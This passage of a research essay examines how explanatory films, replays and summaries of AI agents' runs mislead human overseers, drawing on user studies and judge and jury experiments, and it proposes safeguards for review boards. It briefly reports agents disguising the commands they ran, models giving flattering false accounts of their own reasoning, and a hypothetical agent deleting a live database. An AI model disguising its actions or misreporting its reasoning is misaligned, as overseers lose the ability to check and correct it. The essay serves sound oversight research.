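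*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people's final decisions were 10–19% more accurate when they saw supporting explanations only while their trust in the AI was low. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and in one task it made people with low trust more likely to reject good advice. The researchers suspect that people found the explanations less credible after constant exposure to misleading ones.

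### Finding an agent's mistakes

Checking an agent's work is harder than judging one prediction because the mistake could be in any of dozens of steps, but visual displays can help. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong, and why. They were faster and more accurate with a visualization of the run than with the agent's ordinary terminal output.

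In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company the answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. They asked whether each answer was correct, rather than where the agent went wrong, which would have revealed that there was a mistake. Participants worked with three summaries of the agent's run: a flowchart of its steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements along with the agent's assumptions. They could also open the full record.

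| Summary | Correct answers recognized | Incorrect answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 92% | 39% |
| Text with links | 83% | 52% |
| Checklist | 100% | 65% |

The flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process, did worst at helping people catch errors. People who missed a mistake often said the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart could be accurate about the steps and still mislead people, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and misread a web page halfway through.

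The percentages for incorrect answers are based on only about 23 judgments per summary, so the difference between the flowchart and the checklist is about six judgments. The tasks also differed between summaries, and some may have been harder. But the reasons participants gave are consistent with the percentages, which makes the explanation more convincing.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the best features into a new interface and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right.

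People probably pay less attention outside the laboratory, where they have no time set aside for checking. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

### Replays of agents

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, provide the best evidence on moving images, and it is favorable. They showed 280 people a simulated agent that collects colored balls on a grid and tries to avoid lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then offered an updated agent. Some updates made the agent worse, though people tend to assume that their feedback helped. In each of five rounds, most participants watched the old and new agents side by side and decided which to keep.

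One group watched a replay of both agents on the board its members had just corrected, and another watched a replay on the board where the agents' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, the second group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the first.

Both groups saw accurate replays of what the agents did. The familiar board worked better for judging whether an update had helped on that board, and when it had, 89.8% of the first group's choices were right. People went wrong when they generalized from that board. An accurate recording can therefore lead most viewers to the wrong conclusion if it shows an unrepresentative moment, and a well-chosen one can correct a bias they already had.

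Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had a scoring rule and could run both agents on any board. A company reviewing a coding agent has no single score for good behavior and may prefer clips that show the agent doing well.

A much smaller experiment in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) suggests that video clips selected by software may help people form a theory about an agent but be poor for testing it. Participants had to work out what triggered a change in an agent's behavior. Four of the five people who watched selected clips guessed the trigger after two clips, compared with two of the eight who could search for clips. But the searchers who guessed correctly could then test their idea by requesting clips that contained the trigger. One participant said that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my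 confidence".

### What ratings of trust miss

Solomon and colleagues also asked participants how satisfied they were with the replays. The average rating was 4.98 in the group that watched the familiar board and 4.90 in the group that watched the most revealing board. A developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the most revealing board, even though it was far better at helping people reject harmful updates.

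Ratings alone can't show whether trust is deserved. To test this, researchers have to vary either the fidelity of the explanation or the quality of the model or its answers.

| Study | What it measured | What varied in fidelity or quality |
|---|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues | Agreement, trust, satisfaction, perceived fairness | Nothing |
| Kaufman and colleagues, fairness experiment | Comprehension, perceived bias, trust | The model's fairness |
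| Kaufman and colleagues, other experiments | Comprehension, perceived bias, trust | Nothing |
| Truss and colleagues | Perceived understanding, perceived trust | Nothing |
| Baer and colleagues | Ability to predict the AI, ratings of the explanation | The explanation's fidelity |
| Spillner and colleagues | Changes of mind, correct decisions | Whether the AI was right |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Correct judgments, confidence | Whether the agent's answer was right |
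| Solomon and colleagues | Correct choices, delegation, satisfaction | Whether the new agent was better |

Studies that did not vary any conditions are still useful because they show how easily trust can change. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also reports only participants' impressions. People were more satisfied with an AI system after using its visual explanations, but their ratings of its accuracy barely changed.

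A study must vary quality to measure how strongly an unfaithful picture persuades people, but that alone is not enough. Spillner and colleagues included wrong answers, but most of their participants hardly read the explanations. Baer and colleagues controlled fidelity best, but they didn't ask anyone to act on the AI's answers. An experiment that used their method and also had participants decide whether to accept the AI's output would give a much better estimate.

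### No test of generated video yet

The replays in these experiments differ greatly from the film in the database case. They showed moves the agents actually made, drawn by a simulator. They had no narrator or face, and nothing on the grid represented what an agent noticed or intended.

Recent work on explaining agents' behavior often collects only user ratings. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which people watch pairs of gameplay clips and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports that people rated causal diagrams of an agent's behavior highly, including on whether they felt able to anticipate its next moves. Testing whether they could anticipate those moves would have been more informative.

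*VisualTalk-Bench* (2026) compares six systems that turn a question into a video explanation, and several of the systems use a synthetic presenter. It scores the videos but does not measure their effect on what viewers believe.

No published experiment appears to have tested a generated video of an AI agent's behavior on real overseers. Existing studies don't even establish whether such a video would persuade ordinary people more than a written account making the same claims, so the board's film might do no more harm than a badly written memo.

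Researchers could run this experiment by setting up an agent whose software cuts off a warning before it reaches the model, and waiting for a run in which the agent deletes a test database. They would know that the model had not noticed the warning. One film of the run could show the warning being cut off, and another could show a robot seeing it and carrying on. Separate groups could read the same two accounts as text. If auditors and board members accepted the false account more often as a film than as text, and the true account no more often, the film would have made their judgment worse.

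## Whether the jury findings apply to AI overseers

Until someone tests generated films on real overseers, the case for worrying about the board's film rests on an argument from juries:

1. Animations can move mock jurors away from what the evidence supports.
2. They do so through mental processes that experts share with laypeople.
3. Visual explanations of AI have the features that trigger those processes.
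4. Overseers often have no opposing party and no independent view of the facts, so nothing corrects the effect.
5. Such explanations may therefore sway overseers whatever their fidelity.

The claim about mock jurors is the safest of these because it is only that animations can mislead them, and Kassin and Dunn's film of an implausible fall is enough to support that. But the simulations of the Indiana crash had no detectable effect, so nobody knows how often animations mislead jurors, let alone overseers. The other claims need more testing.

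### What judges cannot ignore

Judges resemble overseers more closely than jurors do, because judges are trained, decide many cases, and are legally expected to ignore information they should not use. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave written cases to judges at five conferences. Some versions of each case included information the judges were supposed to disregard.

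In one case, a truck had hit a 31-year-old teacher, who lost his right arm, and the judges had to set damages for his pain and suffering. Judges who knew that he had demanded $175,000 to settle before trial awarded $612,000 on average, compared with about $1.4 million from judges who saw no figure. When the demand was $10 million, the average was $2.2 million, compared with $808,000 without it. The medians differed less. The median award was $500,000 with the low demand and $600,000 without it, and $1 million with the high demand and $700,000 without it. These differences appeared even though the case materials had reminded the judges that settlement talks are not admissible at trial.

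In another case, a consultant claimed that a movie studio had promised him a producer's credit. Among judges who saw only the ordinary evidence, 56% ruled for him. Others also read a conversation in which he told his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of the 24 judges who ruled that this conversation was privileged, and therefore inadmissible, 29% found for him, compared with 25% of the 12 who ruled that it was not privileged. The groups were small, but excluding the conversation seems to have done little to reduce its influence on the judges.

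The consultant's admission was relevant and probably true, so judges who let it influence them may have reached a more accurate verdict. The experiment shows that experts struggle to disregard what they have learned, but not that the form of evidence misleads them. The finding still matters for the review board, because a member who learns that the robot's hesitation was invented then has to disregard it. An invented detail might be easier to discount than a true one, but Judge Lang knew that AI had made the Pelkey video and still treated the forgiveness it expressed as Pelkey's own.

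The judges did better on some questions, such as whether a police officer had good enough grounds to search a car that smelled of drugs. Of the judges who decided before any search, 24% said yes, compared with 28% of those who knew that the search had turned up ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon. The experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a 30-point difference but only about a 20% chance of detecting a ten-point one, so it could have missed a modest hindsight bias.

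Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have simple rules of thumb for common search questions and apply them regardless of what the search found. Engel (2022) similarly reports in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, that legal education reduces the effect of stereotypes, but only when the rules people learn are simple. Such rules could also help AI overseers, but they have no established ones for deciding why an agent acted.

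Experience in general offers weaker protection. Engel finds that judges are prone to hindsight bias and other common errors, and cites an experiment in which they were not much better than jurors at disregarding biasing information. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same simulated case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The students' decisions followed the law, but the judges' decisions followed their sympathies instead. Only about eight judges saw each version of the case, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

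Laypeople are not always easy to sway, either. In online experiments with 1,432 Americans, *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2026) found that learning about a defendant's criminal record had no significant effect on judgments of guilt. Overall, legal training and experience sometimes reduce biases but often don't (Teichman, Zamir and Ritov, 2023, *Biases in legal decision-making*).

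### Gruesome words and apparent intent

Unlike those experiments, *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) changed the form of the evidence while keeping the facts the same, though with words instead of pictures. In the study, 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal lawyers and 64 members of the public read short stories in which one person harms another. Half read gruesome descriptions of the injuries, and the other half read plain ones.

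The gruesome wording led members of the public to rate the acts as morally worse, but it had no significant effect on the judges or the lawyers. This is the best evidence against the argument from juries, because it suggests that professionals can learn to disregard a vivid presentation.

The same experiment also compared stories of deliberate and accidental harm in which the injuries were equivalent. All three groups rated the deliberate harms as more severe. The professionals rated accidental harms lower than the public did, which Baez and colleagues describe as less bias. But the professionals rated deliberate harms about as high as the public did, so the gap between the two kinds of harm was wider among the professionals. Expertise seems to have protected them from the influence of gory language, but not from the influence of intent on how severe they judged the harm to be. The influence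 of intent is more relevant to the board, because its film has no gore but makes a deletion look deliberate.

### Experts who work with images

Soccer referees are experts who judge moving images, and they get much more feedback than most professionals. Yet in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, 88 elite referees from five countries gave harsher penalties when they saw tackles in slow motion, even though both versions of each tackle showed the same action. Mather and Breivik found no consistent bias among English officials, so experts may be susceptible only to some clips or in some conditions.

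People who build AI models can also misread visual explanations of them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two visual tools for explaining models, and surveyed 197 data scientists. One tool was SHAP, which produces the bar charts of factors described earlier. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few of those surveyed could accurately describe what the charts showed.

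The study is dated in some respects, since data scientists have had six more years to get used to such charts. It also doesn't show whether laypeople would have done worse, or whether the same information in a table would have misled the data scientists as much. But it is good evidence that knowing how to build a model doesn't guarantee that someone can read an explanation of it.

Expertise helps when experts can compare an explanation with what they already know. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* cites research in which practitioners dismissed suspicious results because they over-trusted a visualization, but also research in which experts used their prior knowledge to decide how far to trust a model. A radiologist who sees a heat map highlighting the corner of an X-ray knows that pneumonia doesn't occur there, but a reviewer who sees a robot hesitate has no comparable knowledge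 of what an agent does before it deletes a database.

### From courtroom films to AI explanations

The jury research applies to some kinds of explanation more than others. For still charts, the user studies are better evidence than any mock-jury study. More of the jury research applies to a replay of an agent's logged actions, because a replay has a speed, a viewpoint and a selection of moments. The board's film also has a character who seems to notice things and make decisions, so it is the closest of the three to a courtroom reenactment.

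Even that film differs from a reenactment, which jurors can compare with their own experience of how people walk, fall and drive. A language model has no head to turn, so the robot's gesture has meaning only because people make the same one. Viewers may find the film more persuasive because they have nothing to compare it with, just as animations seemed to matter more for a plane crash than for a car crash. They may instead dismiss a cartoon robot as decoration. Nobody has tested which is more likely.

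### Who can correct a misleading film

The two settings differ most in what happens after the film ends.

| | Jury trial | Company review board |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the image | An animator or expert working for one side | The company, its contractor or an AI model |
| Who can challenge it | The other side, with questions, witnesses and a film of its own | Nobody, unless the company appoints someone |
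| What the decision-makers can check | Only what the parties present | The log, the engineers and reruns of the agent |
| Whether they learn the truth later | Rarely | Sometimes about events, rarely about motives |
| How many cases they decide | Usually one | Often many |
| What an error costs | Liberty or money for the people in one case | Harm from everything the agent does next, until the board reverses its decision |

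Overseers can check an account more thoroughly than jurors can. Norris notes that jurors are not allowed to question witnesses, so they may have to decide on an incomplete account. A board member who doubts the film can look up action 37 and ask an engineer whether the warning reached the model. Overseers can therefore examine the events independently, but they may not have time to do so, as with the 1,300 transcripts from the break-in, and they may be unable to determine motives from the log.

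Jurors have the advantage of hearing from opposing parties. Engel describes a 1972 experiment in which researchers deliberately biased people against one side of a case and then had them act as judges. These judges were less biased when the two sides argued against each other than under an inquisitorial procedure, in which an official led the inquiry. A board that hears only the company's account has no opposing party and often no independent investigator. But Engel also reports that cross-examination does little to protect courts from mistaken eyewitnesses, who can sincerely believe something false, as people misled by a film can.

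A board might seem safer than a single reviewer because its members can outvote a colleague who gets something wrong. In one experiment that Engel cites, panels made fewer errors than individuals, and simply adding up votes was enough to achieve this. Suppose each of five members has a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

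$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 84\%$$

But the members all watch the same film. If it reduces each member's chance of being right to 40%, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time. Voting corrects mistakes that only a few members make, but when the film misleads most of them, the majority is right less often than a single member would be.

Overseers also judge many cases, which should help them learn, but only if they find out when they were wrong. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 explanations in a year and accepts 12 of the 20 that are inaccurate. If a quarter of these mistakes lead to a visible failure, the reviewer gets three chances to learn, and has to trace each failure back to the explanation. When the reviewer rejects an agent because of a film that was too harsh, the agent never runs again and nobody discovers the error. The groups of judges in the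 2005 experiments averaged between 7 and 14 years of experience, and Wistrich and colleagues found no sign that more experienced judges were better at disregarding the settlement demands or the privileged conversation.

Errors also have different consequences for juries and boards. A wrong verdict is hard to undo, while a board can withdraw an agent the day after approving it. But the agent may work for thousands of customers in the meantime. Wrongly blaming an agent can be just as serious. If the surrounding software had cut off the warning, the board will withdraw a sound agent, keep the faulty software and perhaps lose another database.

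The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. Fidelity does affect people's judgments. In the user studies, people trusted a fairer loan model more and predicted an AI's answers better with accurate heat maps. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a film's form can sway overseers on questions where they can't tell an accurate explanation from an inaccurate one. They usually can't tell when the question is about an agent's motive, but they can check whether a warning appeared by looking at the log.

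### When the explaining model belongs to the developer

Jurors know which side paid for an animation and can take that into account. Overseers may be less wary of a film that an AI model made from a log, because it looks like the output of an instrument. But somebody chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which of its films to show. A developer that generates ten films and picks the one that test viewers find clearest is selecting for plausibility, even if everyone involved is honest.

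It isn't always obvious which version suits the developer. A company that sells an agent might prefer a film in which a customer's software cut off the warning. A company that built the surrounding software and bought the agent elsewhere might prefer one in which the robot ignores the warning. So the board's film isn't necessarily a statement against the company's interest just because it makes the agent look bad.

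The conflict is sharper when a model explains its own behavior. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models tend to agree with people and flatter them, so a reviewer who asks "Did you ignore the warning?" may get a fluent account of how the model ignored it, even if it didn't. Asking a model to explain a decision can also change the decision, so runs with an explanation may not be representative of runs without one.

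A model that explains itself may also repeat its own mistakes. Suppose the agent misread a path name and deleted the live database, mistaking it for a test copy. If the same model then reads the log and writes the film's script, it could easily misread the path again and describe a routine cleanup. A model from another company might catch the error, but it would have no better access to the agent's reasons, because it too would be working from the log.

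Unlike a human witness, a model faces no penalty for perjury. Herrewijnen and colleagues sensibly recommend treating a model's account of its reasoning as an argument to evaluate, not as a faithful record.

### An experiment with trained reviewers

The experiment suggested earlier, which compares true and false accounts of a cut-off warning as films and as texts, could test this conclusion directly if the participants were trained reviewers with real agent logs. It would also need runs in which the model received the warning and made a harmful change anyway, because otherwise reviewers could succeed by always blaming the software. Reviewers would have to judge only whether the warning reached the model, not what the model "noticed".

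The altered account of each run would keep every logged action the same and change only what happened to the warning. The film's narrator would read the text version aloud so that both formats made the same claims. Some reviewers could also open the log and the surrounding software's settings, which would show whether access to the facts protects them. Comparing the reviewers with a group of laypeople would show whether training also protects them.

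Mather and Breivik provide a useful model for assigning cases. Each official saw each of 60 incidents once, in one of four combinations of playback speed, and the researchers rotated the combinations so that every incident appeared equally often in each. Reviewers could likewise see each run only once, with the format and accuracy of its explanation varying between reviewers, so that an unusually confusing log would affect every condition equally.

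Reviewers would accept or reject each account and choose a remedy, such as repairing the software or withdrawing the agent. The researchers would score both choices against what had happened, which is a firmer standard than the sports experiments had. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of experts, who could watch each clip at both speeds and so might have been open to the same bias.

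The experiment would have to be much larger than most studies of overseers. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of the altered texts and 40% of the altered films. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about this many judgments of altered accounts in each format:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{0.1^2} \approx 353$$

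That makes 706 in total. If each reviewer judged 24 runs, half of them with altered accounts, the experiment would need at least 59 reviewers. It would probably need closer to 100, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. By comparison, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of summaries had about 23 judgments of incorrect answers for each format.

Showing altered accounts half the time would also make reviewers more suspicious than they are at work, where most explanations are presumably honest. The researchers could alter only 4 accounts in 24, but they would then need at least 177 reviewers. They could start with fewer reviewers by altering half the accounts, then repeat the study with fewer altered accounts only if the films made a difference.

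If trained reviewers accepted altered films no more often than altered texts, the argument from juries would fail for cases like these. If the films misled only reviewers who had no access to the log and the software settings, giving overseers that access would matter more than banning films. Regulators should be most worried if reviewers with full access still accepted altered films more often than altered texts because they felt no need to check.

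## Safeguards for AI explanation media

Review boards have to decide what to do with films like the one in the database case before that experiment is done. Most of the safeguards they could adopt have a counterpart in court. Researchers have tested warnings and judges' instructions in dozens of experiments, but the support for several other safeguards is mostly inferred from related findings.

### Labels and disclosure

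Labeling a film as AI-made costs almost nothing, but the Arizona appeals court thought no disclaimer could fix the problems with the Pelkey video. The court's only evidence was one judge's remarks, and experiments give a better idea of how well labels work.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the most informative one, 275 people watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official in a bar, admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw the real recording with noise covering the incriminating words. Before watching, some people read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. Everyone then rated the official's guilt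 from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

| Average rating of guilt | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29, so the deepfake raised ratings by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific one. The specific warning removed about 63% of the effect. Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the people who read a warning and agreed the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining effect.

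Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that using a fictional official may have confused participants about what counted as evidence. Some may have treated the deepfake as part of the story, as moviegoers do when they decide a character is guilty.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but not to the level of people who had never seen the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover told some viewers that the witness had convictions for fraud. The voiceover and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect. Later corrections also seem to only partly work. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize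 they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which fact-checks failed to undo all the harm to a politician's reputation.

The generic warning also made people less willing to believe the real recording, although it didn't make them significantly more likely to think it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings for this reason. A company that stamped "may contain errors" on every replay would probably make its accurate replays less credible too.

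Those videos could all pass for recordings, but nobody on the review board would mistake a cartoon robot for a recording, so the board would learn nothing new from an "AI-generated" label. It would be more useful to show the specific doubt on screen while the robot turns its head, for example "We don't know whether the warning reached the model."

### Limiting instructions

A limiting instruction lets jurors use an item for only one purpose, while an instruction to disregard tells them to ignore it completely. Many lawyers think neither works. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* cites a 2000 review which concluded that limiting instructions are at best "relatively ineffective" and may draw attention to the evidence. It also cites a 2006 analysis of more than 40 studies that found general instructions inadequate.

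Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, disagrees. He lists 33 experiments with mock jurors, and their results vary widely. In a 1959 study, jurors told to ignore a defendant's insurance awarded more money than jurors who heard about the insurance without objection. In a 1973 study, an instruction eliminated the effect of a defendant's criminal record. Sklansky concludes that instructions probably work, but imperfectly.

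Sklansky's criticism of the pessimistic studies is convincing. Several compared jurors who had heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who had never heard the evidence. That comparison can show whether an instruction removes the evidence's effect entirely, but not whether it reduces it. Measuring a reduction also requires a group that gets the evidence without the instruction. The deepfake experiments had both comparison groups and found a partial effect, which a study without the second group would have recorded as a failure. Sklansky also points out that hardly any of the 33 results have been replicated, which weakens the optimistic ones as well.

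Two patterns in his review could help a review board. First, instructions tend to work better when jurors deliberate, partly because jurors remind each other to set the evidence aside. In one experiment, deliberating jurors changed their verdicts after an instruction but not their private beliefs. That would still help a board, because its decision matters more than what each member privately believes. Second, the reason given for an instruction can matter. In a 1997 study, jurors told to ignore a wiretap did so when they heard that it was unreliable, but less consistently when they heard that the police had obtained it illegally. So "ignore the robot's pause, because the animator made it up" should work better than "this film is for illustration only".

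Newer experiments are less encouraging. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, gave 624 people a short murder case. Some learned of an old conviction that the judge told them to disregard. Others got the same instruction along with four kinds of help:

- a request at the start to commit to ignoring inadmissible evidence
- a request for advice to future jurors on how to do so
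- an explanation of why the evidence was unreliable or irrelevant
- a defense lawyer's suggestion that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak

The odds of convicting were 1.47 times as high with the instruction alone as with the full package. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The experiment's four groups did not differ significantly overall. The old conviction also had no measurable effect on people who heard about it without any objection, so the instruction had little to correct. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence for the package and almost no evidence against ordinary instructions.

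People sometimes don't take in an instruction at all. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024), a judge's instruction about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' decisions. Only 6.5% of the jurors mentioned it when asked to summarize the judge's instructions, and 25% later said they did not remember receiving it.

An instruction can also change judgments without improving them. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (2015) tested a detailed instruction on how to judge eyewitnesses. The instruction made mock jurors less willing to convict, but no better at telling strong eyewitness evidence from weak. It took about 15 minutes to read in a trial of about 35 minutes, so its length alone may have made jurors suspicious. A board that heard a long lecture on misleading films might likewise reject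 both accurate and inaccurate films.

### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

Article 14's human oversight requirements are not yet binding. They are part of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in the summer of 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*. The EU postponed these rules through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December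 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

The article may not help the review board, even in 2028. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but a software agent that maintains a customer database usually falls outside them. The article is also about relying on a system's own output, which probably doesn't include a film the company later makes about the system.

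Where Article 14 applies, a company shouldn't expect awareness alone to protect its overseers from being misled. People who knew a video was fake still relied on it, and people who knew the true length of an event still saw more intent when they watched it in slow motion. The power to override a system is more valuable, provided overseers have an independent way to tell when to use it.

### Access to the record behind the image

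The board could ask the company for the agent's log, the settings of the surrounding software, the instructions to the video generator and all the versions of the film the company rejected. It would also need a list of assumptions, such as how long the robot should hesitate.

Illustrative aids often fall outside the ordinary exchange of evidence before trial, but *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* notes that many courts require parties to disclose them to their opponents in advance, because a complex aid may take time to analyze. Access to the underlying data can also affect whether a court admits an animation. Ted Brooks, one of the trial consultants who discussed the Murtha film in The Jury Expert, recommends attacking the data behind an animation, and says his side had recently used this method to have one excluded. He argues that a witness who can't explain how an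 animation was made leaves reasonable doubt about its accuracy.

The rejected versions of the database film would show which details vary from clip to clip. The software settings matter even more because they could show that the software shortened long outputs before passing them to the model.

This safeguard is weak because people may not look at the record. In the experiment with flowcharts of an agent's steps, participants could open the full record, yet they caught only 39% of the incorrect answers. In the study of student dropouts, people often spent less than five seconds on an explanation. A board should therefore make one person responsible for checking the record and reporting back, instead of giving every member a link. That person also has to check whether the record is reliable, since METR found agents that had disguised the commands they ran.

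Companies will object that logs contain customers' data and trade secrets. An independent examiner who signs a confidentiality agreement can usually solve that problem without the board having to see everything.

### A rival account

A second film could show the software cutting off the warning before it reaches the model. The opposing party would present that film in court. The best evidence on this safeguard for AI explanations comes from the May 2026 experiment on false trust by Palod and colleagues, though it tested text, not images.

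The participants were 125 high school graduates, who knew enough science and math to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a fixed payment. The full results cover five groups, including one that saw only a summary of the model's reasoning:

| What people saw with each problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
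|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust here means the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest with arguments on both sides, followed by the full reasoning, the summary and the one-sided argument.

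In Palod and colleagues' figures, every kind of explanation reduced false trust below the level for the answer alone, although they conclude that only the two-sided arguments did. They also write that only the two-sided arguments led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the summaries did too, by smaller margins.

The differences are also small for an experiment of this size, and the main text reports no significance tests. People who saw both sides accepted about seven fewer wrong answers, out of nearly 100 in each group, than people who saw only the answer. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in false trust runs from 20 percentage points lower with both sides to 7 points higher. The one-point gap between the two-sided arguments and the full reasoning is almost no evidence that either works better.

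Results for people with different levels of knowledge are even less certain, but they matter to a board. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, false trust was slightly lower with the full reasoning (43.9%) than with both arguments (45.9%). Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, people who saw both arguments judged correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people who saw only the AI's answer. These groups were small and self-selected, so the differences may be due to chance. The lower accuracy could also be a real harm, if a fluent argument against a right answer persuades people to abandon what they know.

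A printed example shows how that could happen. The AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, and DeepSeek V3 was asked to give reasons why the answer might be wrong. It listed mistakes someone could make on such a problem but did not identify any in the solution. A rival account of the deletion could be just as uninformative. "Perhaps the software cut off the warning" is a useful challenge only if someone has checked whether the software ever cuts off outputs.

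People's sense of how useful an explanation was proved a poor guide to its quality. When they said that the model's full reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said it had not helped, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. A board therefore shouldn't choose between two films by asking which one made the incident clearer.

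The deepfake experiments offer another reason to present a rival account. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using a false account after a warning because the warning doesn't give them another explanation of the event. If so, telling the board only that the robot's decision is unproven will work less well than also showing what else could have happened. This is a hypothesis, because neither experiment included an alternative explanation.

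When a company shows a board a film of its own account, an independent engineer with access to the record should write the rival account for a second film. The company should not make both films, because it could make the rival slower, duller or easier to dismiss, even without meaning to. Both films should have the same length and style. If the evidence clearly rules out one account, the board should see that evidence instead of a film of that account.

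### Recorded, inferred or invented

Filmmakers could label each element of a film as recorded, inferred, or invented. Recorded elements appear in the log, inferred elements are conclusions that someone can defend with evidence, and invented elements are there only because the filmmakers needed something to show. In the board's film, the deletion is recorded, the agent's supposed decision is at best inferred, and the robot's desk is invented.

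Courts require something like labeling when they have a witness explain which parts of an animation rest on measurements. Feigenson and Spiesel suggested in The Jury Expert that the two parts of the Murtha film be labeled, but their suggestion did not come from an experiment. The closest evidence is discouraging, because labeling the playback speed in the basketball experiment did not remove the slow-motion bias.

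Partial labeling may also backfire. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which labels on some misleading items led people to assume that unlabeled items were accurate. If a film labels the robot's pause as invented but leaves the size of the warning unlabeled, viewers may take the size as fact. Every element therefore needs a label, but a film with a dozen labels on screen is hard to watch.

Cutting invented details is usually better than labeling them. Labels make more sense for inferences, which a board may need to consider. Someone other than the filmmaker should assign the labels, because a filmmaker who believes the agent ignored the warning could sincerely mark that as recorded fact.

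### Reading the record before the film

Board members could read the relevant part of the log and write down their conclusions before they see any film. Trials have no close counterpart, because judges normally tell jurors to keep an open mind until they have heard all the evidence. But if Norris is right that a compelling animation can lead people to give later evidence less weight, the log should come first.

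The method also lets board members measure how much the film influenced them. Suppose they put the probability that the warning reached the model at 50% on average after reading the log, and at 75% after watching the film. The film contains no new evidence on this point, so anyone whose estimate rose should be able to name a log entry they had missed or misunderstood. If nobody can, the increase of 25 percentage points is probably due to persuasion beyond accuracy.

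People who write down a first judgment can still be misled by the AI. In the dropout study, people also chose before they saw the AI's suggestion, and many switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Conversely, someone who misreads the log and commits to a conclusion in writing may be reluctant to change it when an accurate film shows the mistake. Keeping the first judgments private until the end would make it easier for members to change their minds.

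### Keeping the film out of the final discussion

Rule 107 normally keeps illustrative aids out of the jury room. A board could likewise make its final decision without the film, using the log, the engineers' findings and the written accounts.

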